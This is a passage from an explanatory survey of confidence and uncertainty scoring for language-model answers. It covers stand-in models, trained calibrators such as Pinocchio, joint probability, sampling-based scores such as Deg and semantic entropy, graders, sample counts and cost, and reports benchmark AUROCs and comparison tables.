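4. To score a new response, they run the stand-in over the text and read its logits at every token.

For each token, Cui and colleagues calculate one quantity that is high when the leading candidates have similar logits and another that is high when those logits are all low. They multiply the two and average the result over the least reliable tokens, so the final score is not a product of probabilities. Scoring a response takes one pass through the small model and no further calls to the target model.

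In principle, imitation could recover the target's joint probabilities, because log loss moves the stand-in's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data. With enough unfiltered samples at temperature 1, those frequencies would match the target's probabilities. But this method selects the responses that agree with one another. If a target answered "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times, the selection would favour "Canberra", and the stand-in would learn to assign it a higher probability than the target does. The stand-in would also have to generalise from about 100 prompts to everything else a user might ask.

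The experiments suggest that imitation contributes little to the score. On TruthfulQA, with GPT-4 as the target, the 3-billion-parameter stand-in had an AUROC of 0.808 after training on GPT-4's responses and 0.778 without that training. The gains for two other targets were similar, at 0.021 and 0.025. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from a small Llama model's uncertainty about the response text. Larger stand-ins weren't always better. For responses by Llama 2 70B, the 3-billion-parameter version did better than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

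A stand-in model's probabilities mainly reflect the stand-in itself. If it assigns an answer a low probability, the answer may be wrong, or the smaller model may lack information that the target model has. Counting the tokens on which two outside models diverge has the same limitation.

### Training a separate model to judge responses

An external calibrator learns from examples to predict whether a response is correct. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected 32,419 responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3, to questions from 20 benchmarks, some with images. They labelled each response as correct or incorrect, then fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the question, the response, and the names of the benchmark and the responding model, followed by "Is the answer correct?"

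The score is the probability that the calibrator gives to the token "yes". The calibrator is a separate model from the one that wrote the response, and the score does not use the probabilities of the response's own tokens. Scoring takes a single pass through the calibrator, or through a released 0.8-billion-parameter version that does about as well.

Pinocchio reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new questions answered by the seven models. A second test left out the model's name and used thirteen models, from eight organisations, whose responses were not in its training data. The average AUROC was 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-6 Astra, which returns no logprobs at any setting, it was 0.804.

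Its numerical scores transferred less well than its rankings. On four of the unseen models, the ECE was 0.259. Fitting a correction curve to 100 labelled responses reduced this to between 0.06 and 0.08.

A calibrator could achieve a high AUROC just by recognising difficult questions, as an untrained stand-in does. Hayes and colleagues tested this on 397 questions that some of the seven models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. All responses to a question share its difficulty, so a score based on difficulty alone would have an AUROC of 0.5 within each question. Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.726, so it must use the response, although its advantage is smaller when difficulty can't help.

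Removing parts of the input gives a similar picture.

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.863 |
| Without the model's name | 0.850 |
| Without the model's and benchmark's names | 0.813 |
| Without the text of the question | 0.805 |
| Only the first 200 characters of the response | 0.790 |

The benchmark's name, which wouldn't come with an ordinary user's question, seems to help more than the model's name, probably because some benchmarks are much harder than others. The average AUROC within single benchmarks was 0.793, which also suggests that differences between benchmarks account for part of the overall figure.

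Pinocchio gets information about the target model's state only from the text. Suppose two models answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, one with a joint probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.1. The calibrator receives the same response from both, so without a model name it must give them the same score. The wording could reveal some uncertainty, but adding or removing hedges such as "maybe" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02. When the researchers swapped in other models' answers but kept the original model's name, the scores still tended to be higher for correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.705.

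So Pinocchio seems to have learned to judge how hard a question is and how plausible an answer looks, and it uses its own knowledge for both. Its performance also depends on the mistakes in its training data. When Hayes and colleagues trained it only on the four strongest of the seven models, its average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding responses from the three weaker models raised this to 0.814.

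Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found little sign that a model has an advantage in judging its own answers. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right in 77.6% of cases and Qwen's in 78.2%. This is a weak test, because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would do as well.

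In a second, more informative experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict the correctness of eight models at once. It judged its own answers with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on those answers. The first version had eight times as many examples, so the result is better evidence that data about other models' mistakes helps than that the model lacks self-knowledge. In a version that saw only the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that answered, removing the name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847, so which model wrote an answer may matter little for predicting whether it is correct.

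External calibrators are likely to fail on answers that are wrong but plausible. On chemistry, graduate-level science and professional questions, Pinocchio gave 17% to 22% of the incorrect answers a score above 0.8. Its AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.96 across benchmarks. Unfamiliar subjects are also a problem. When the researchers excluded whole subject areas from training, the ECE on those areas was 0.271. Correcting the scores with about 100 labelled examples from the new area reduced the ECE to 0.050 but could not restore Pinocchio's lost ranking ability.

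## How the score and its substitutes compare in experiments

Researchers disagree about how well joint probability compares with its substitutes. On short factual answers it often matches methods that need ten responses, but on summaries it can be no better than guessing. The result also depends on the model, the grader, and which substitutes a study includes.

### An early comparison on GPT-3

Xiong and colleagues made one of the first direct comparisons in 2023, using GPT-3, which returned token probabilities. They prompted the model for several guesses and a probability for each. The table gives the AUROC for the model's stated confidence, the joint probability of everything it wrote, and the joint probability of the answer tokens alone.

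| Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Joint probability | Answer tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 12% | 0.541 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| Date puzzles | 16% | 0.508 | 0.629 | 0.543 |
| Professional law | 45% | 0.495 | 0.511 | 0.612 |
| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 60% | 0.503 | 0.555 | 0.606 |
| Business ethics | 61% | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.670 |

The joint probability ranked answers better than stated confidence on four of the five tasks. Business ethics was the exception, but that set has only about 100 questions, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. No score in the table is good; the joint probability averaged 0.603 and stated confidence averaged 0.542.

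Both did worse when GPT-3 reasoned step by step before answering, with averages of 0.554 and 0.503. The joint probability also became useless as an estimate of the chance that an answer was correct. On four of the five tasks, its ECE was within 0.0003 of the model's accuracy, which happens when nearly every score is close to zero. Scores near zero can also look well calibrated if the model is rarely right. On GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning, the joint probability had an ECE of only 0.077, but GPT-3 got just 12% of those problems right, so scores near zero were close to its accuracy.

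In a separate test on GPT-3.5, Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement among five samples. Agreement had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.564 for stated confidence. The largest gap was on GSM8K, where agreement reached 0.927 and stated confidence 0.548. On StrategyQA the two were almost equal, at 0.608 and 0.598. GPT-3.5 returned no token probabilities at the time, so this test doesn't show how well the joint probability would have done.

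### One greedy response against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues compared G-NLL, which uses the joint probability of a single greedy response, with five entropy scores that each used ten sampled responses. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, which is not a transformer. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SVAMP, a set of elementary mathematics problems. The entropy scores had an advantage because the researchers tuned their sampling temperature on held-out questions for each dataset.

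The table averages the AUROCs over models and datasets. Count-based semantic entropy was the best of the five sampled scores overall.

| Responses | Grader | G-NLL, one response | Count-based semantic entropy, ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrases | Word overlap with the reference | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Short phrases | Language model | 0.719 | 0.709 |
| Full sentences | Language model | 0.617 | 0.606 |
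| All settings | | 0.721 | 0.707 |

G-NLL beat the best sampled score in 13 of 18 settings, though its lead was statistically significant in only five. It lost in all three settings with the instruction-tuned 70B model, and on full sentences from both versions of Falcon Mamba. The largest loss was on full sentences from that 70B model, where G-NLL reached 0.562 and count-based semantic entropy reached 0.600.

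A difference of 0.014 in AUROC has little practical effect for a user. When the researchers discarded the least certain 20% of answers, average accuracy on the rest was 72.9% with G-NLL and 71.8% with count-based semantic entropy. A better reason to use G-NLL is that it achieves this accuracy with a tenth of the sampled text.

### Stronger competitors

The five entropy scores are not the only way to use several samples. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared 28 scores on two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. One that often beat the joint probability, called Deg, measures how similar the sampled responses are to one another. An entailment model gives each pair of responses a similarity s between 0 and 1, and the uncertainty is one minus the average:

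$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{ij}$$

Suppose seven of ten responses name Canberra and three name Sydney, and the similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between them. The similarities add up to 49 + 9 = 58, so the uncertainty is 1 − 58/100 = 0.42. Unlike semantic entropy, Deg doesn't have to decide whether two responses mean exactly the same thing, because it can give a pair that partly agrees a similarity between 0 and 1.

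The table shows prediction-rejection ratios for Mistral 7B, where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Grader | Joint probability | Semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Exact answer | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
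| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exact answer | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | AlignScore | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Translation, German–English | Comet | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Translation, German–English | AlignScore | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

These results fit those of Aichberger and colleagues better than they first appear to. In both studies, the joint probability did better than semantic entropy on short factual answers. But Aichberger and colleagues did not test Deg, which beat both scores on TriviaQA and CoQA. In every row, whichever of Deg and the joint probability did better for Mistral also did better for Stable LM.

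In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with newer models. They tested 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval's programming problems. The models answered both directly and after reasoning, and the researchers evaluated the methods with seven measures of ranking, calibration and coverage. Deg and the closely related EigV, which estimates how many distinct meanings the samples contain, did best overall. But each method's performance also depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first, so the best method overall may not be the best for a particular task.

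### Response length and the type of task

The joint probability outperformed every sampling method on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter with no alternative wordings. Sampling adds little here because the letter's probability is already close to what repeated samples would estimate.

In summarisation, by contrast, many different sentences can summarise an article, so a low joint probability is weak evidence of poor quality. For Stable LM, the ratio on XSum was −0.09 with AlignScore and −0.24 with ROUGE-L, so discarding the least probable summaries left a worse set than discarding at random. However, the summaries were poor overall, with average AlignScores of 0.03 and 0.07 for the two models, compared with over 0.8 on translation.

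Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the responses from all tasks by length. For responses of one or two characters, the ratio was 0.71 for the joint probability and 0.64 for Deg. For responses of more than 210 characters, the joint probability's ratio fell to 0.26, while Deg's was almost unchanged at 0.63. They recommend token probabilities for short answers and sampling for long ones.

The recommendation is reasonable, but the figures probably exaggerate the effect of length. Deg had ratios of 0.77 and 0.78 between 86 and 210 characters, but with the same grader it never exceeded 0.31 on translation or summaries alone. This is probably because each length group mixes tasks. If a group contains good translations and poor summaries, any score that separates the two tasks will have a high ratio, even if it doesn't separate good translations from bad ones.

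Mathematics is another exception to the pattern. The joint probability beat Deg on GSM8K for both models, even though the reference solutions average 129 tokens. Longer solutions are more often wrong, which helps a score that falls with length. Deg may also do worse because it compares whole solutions, and two correct solutions can reach the same number by different steps. Xiong and colleagues compared only the final answers, which may be why agreement did so well on the same problems.

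For long texts, another option is to score each claim separately. Vashurin and colleagues had models write biographies of 100 people, split these into claims, and had GPT-4 label each claim. The joint probability of a claim's tokens separated true from false claims with an AUROC of 0.65 for Mistral 7B in English, but only 0.51 for Yi 6B in Chinese.

Claim-conditioned probability did better, at 0.74 and 0.61. At each token it looks at the most probable alternatives and uses an entailment model to sort them into those that keep the claim's meaning, those that contradict it, and those that do neither. The token's score is

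$$\frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}$$

and the claim's score is the product over its tokens. Suppose a biography gives a birth year of 1879 with a probability of 0.5, the model also gives 1880 a probability of 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 belongs to words that would have started a different statement. The plain token probability is 0.5, but the corrected one is 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, because the other statements cast no doubt on the year. The method requires the top few logprobs at each position, but no further responses.

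### Post-training and model size

The G-NLL experiment tested base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, so it shows how much the result depends on post-training. Averaged over all settings, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.730 for base models and 0.711 for instruction-tuned ones, while count-based semantic entropy barely changed, from 0.708 to 0.707. G-NLL's lead was about 0.02 for base models but only 0.004 for instruction-tuned models, which are the kind most people use.

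The drop was steepest on full sentences from Llama 3.1 70B. G-NLL fell from 0.649 for the base model to 0.562 for the tuned one, while count-based semantic entropy rose from 0.571 to 0.600. This may be because tuning distorts token probabilities more than which answers the model gives. The LM-Polygraph tests can't confirm this, because they compared token-probability scores on whole responses only on base models.

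Model size had a smaller effect in the same experiment. G-NLL led count-based semantic entropy by 0.024 at 8B and by 0.014 at 70B. This is weak evidence of a trend because it comes from only one model family at two sizes.

Stated confidence improves more clearly as models become more capable. Using the simplest prompt, Xiong and colleagues found average AUROCs across eight tasks of 0.513 for GPT-3, 0.551 for GPT-3.5 and 0.627 for GPT-4. In the LM-Polygraph tests of GPT-4o mini, stated confidence beat every sampling method on MMLU, where its best version had a ratio of 0.44 and Deg had 0.30. On TriviaQA, Deg was slightly ahead, with 0.58 against 0.55 for the best version of stated confidence. For the chat version of Stable LM, most forms of stated confidence did far worse than sampling on both question-answering sets with free-form answers.

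Ou and colleagues found that larger models get lower uncertainty scores from every method they tested. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so their uncertainty should fall, and the lower scores aren't evidence that the methods become better at finding errors. A threshold chosen on a small model would let through more answers from a large one, so a developer who changes models should choose a new threshold.

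None of these comparisons includes a frontier model from late 2026. Dai and Wang's AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 for stated confidence, on models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, suggest that the older figures understate how well stated confidence now performs. Most of the newest closed models return no logprobs, so nobody outside the companies can run the same test on their joint probabilities.

### The grader can reverse the result

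In the G-NLL experiment, the same short phrases were labelled twice, once using word overlap and once using a language model as the judge. G-NLL's lead over count-based semantic entropy was 0.019 with the first set of labels and 0.010 with the second. Part of the larger lead may arise because word overlap and the joint probability are both biased towards short responses.

On translation, which score performs better depends on the grader. Averaged over two models and two language pairs, the joint probability had a ratio of 0.40 with Comet and 0.10 with AlignScore, while Deg had 0.32 and 0.26. The joint probability beat Deg in all four comparisons with Comet and lost all four with AlignScore, although the responses and confidence scores were the same under both graders.

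AlignScore checks whether two texts agree in content, while Comet was built to predict human ratings of translations. Deg's entailment model performs a check similar to AlignScore's, so the two may share errors that make Deg look better than it is. Before comparing confidence scores, a developer should therefore choose the grader that detects the errors they care about.

### How many samples are enough

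Xiong and colleagues used five samples, Aichberger and colleagues ten, and Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, fifteen. When Xiong and colleagues varied the number of samples from one to thirteen, AUROC generally rose and then levelled off, while the best number for calibration differed by dataset.

A small sample gives a rough estimate of entropy in particular. Aichberger and colleagues prove that an estimate of the entropy over strings is within ε of the true value, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of samples drawn from the model's own distribution satisfies

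$$N \ge \frac{(b-a)^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

where a and b are the lowest and highest log-probabilities that a response can have. If they differ by 10, an error of at most 0.5 with 95% probability is guaranteed by 738 samples. This is a worst-case guarantee, and far fewer samples will usually do. But it suggests why ten samples can lose to one greedy response, whose score has no sampling error at all.

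Using extra computation to find a more probable response did not improve G-NLL's performance on average. Its average AUROC was 0.721 with greedy decoding and 0.709 with a beam search that kept five partial responses. The search also changed the answers to be graded, so the difference between the two figures does not reflect the score alone. On TriviaQA alone, beam search improved performance slightly, while scoring a random sample instead of the greedy response clearly reduced it.

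On short answers, counting identical samples works nearly as well as grouping them by meaning or using Deg. For the three chat models in the LM-Polygraph tests, the most common string's share of the samples had average ratios of 0.39, 0.32 and 0.31. Grouping the strings by meaning gave 0.39, 0.33 and 0.33, and Deg gave 0.41, 0.36 and 0.34.

### Judges and combined scores

Bouchard and Chauhan compared four types of score on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. The scores were based on token probabilities, comparisons of sampled responses, a language model's judgement of whether the answer was correct, or a weighted average of the others. They tested the length-normalised probability and the minimum token probability, but not the plain joint probability. They could get token probabilities only from Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the table covers that model.

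The measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For each score, the researchers chose a threshold above which an answer is accepted as correct. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that are accepted. The first three columns show the best score of each type.

| Benchmark | Sampling | Token probabilities | Judge | Weighted average |
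|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (science) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open (search queries) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (trivia) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Sampling outperforms token probabilities on every benchmark, but the comparison favours sampling because its column shows the best of six scores, while the token-probability column shows the best of two, both picked after the results were known. On three benchmarks the gap is at most 0.02, even though sampling requires fifteen extra responses per question.

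High F1 values can also be misleading. Gemini got 70% of the SVAMP problems right, so accepting every answer would give a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. Token probabilities improve on that F1 by only 0.04, and the judge does much worse than accepting everything. The judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are long out of date, and Bouchard and Chauhan expect newer models to judge better.

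The minimum token probability did better than the length-normalised probability on the four benchmarks with multiple-choice or open text answers, but worse on the two mathematics benchmarks. A mathematical solution has many steps where several continuations are acceptable, so its least probable token is often unrelated to any error.

The weighted average beat the best single score only on GSM8K. It tied on two benchmarks and was slightly worse on three. Developers can use it without knowing in advance which score will work, but they need graded answers to learn the weights.

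Fixed combinations are riskier. Xiong and colleagues weighted each of GPT-4's sampled answers by its stated confidence and compared this with unweighted agreement among the answers on six tasks. Weighting raised the AUROC on five tasks, with the largest gain, 0.281, on business ethics. On GSM8K it lowered the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.410, which left both methods with the same six-task average of 0.669.

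### Cost per answer

With logprob access, computing the joint probability requires no further calls and adds no noticeable delay. Sampling ten more responses produces eleven times as much output. GPT-6.1 Sol charges $10 per million output tokens, so 1,000 answers of 300 tokens cost $3, and ten more samples of each cost another $30, excluding reasoning tokens. The model doesn't return logprobs, so its users can't compute the joint probability.

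A model can generate samples in parallel, so the wait doesn't have to grow tenfold, but comparing them still takes time. Bouchard and Chauhan advise against using entailment models for the comparison when a fast reply matters, and suggest simpler comparisons or a judge model instead. A judge model needs one more call, with the question and answer as input and only a word or two as output. Stated confidence can be part of the original answer, which adds a few tokens.

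The extra model calls that sampling requires are easiest to justify for summaries, where the joint probability fails, and for mathematics problems whose final answers a program can compare. For multiple-choice questions, a user with logprobs would get a worse score by sampling, despite the extra calls. The table lists the methods by the access they need. Extra calls in the table are to the model that wrote the answer, except in the row for judges.

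| Method | Access | Extra calls | Does well | Does badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint probability of the greedy response | Logprobs | 0 | Multiple choice; short factual answers; base models | Summaries; full sentences from a large tuned model |
| Length-normalised probability | Logprobs | 0 | Mathematics, compared with the minimum token probability | Full sentences |
| Minimum token probability | Logprobs | 0 | Multiple choice and short open answers | Mathematics with written working |
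| Claim-conditioned probability | Top few logprobs | 0 | Single claims in a long text | Chinese biographies, where it was only slightly informative |
| Semantic entropy with token probabilities | Logprobs | About 10 | Summaries | Multiple choice |
| Agreement on final answers | Text only | 5 to 15 | Mathematics | Errors that the model repeats |
| Deg | Text only | About 10 | Trivia; questions about a passage; summaries | Multiple choice; comparing whole mathematical solutions |
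| Stated confidence | Text only | 0 or 1 | Multiple choice with more capable models | Older and smaller models |
| Language model as judge | Text only | 1 | Quick checks where sampling is too slow | Mathematics, with the older judges tested |
| Tuned weighted average | Depends on its parts | Sum of its parts | Tasks where the best single score is unknown | Tasks without graded answers |
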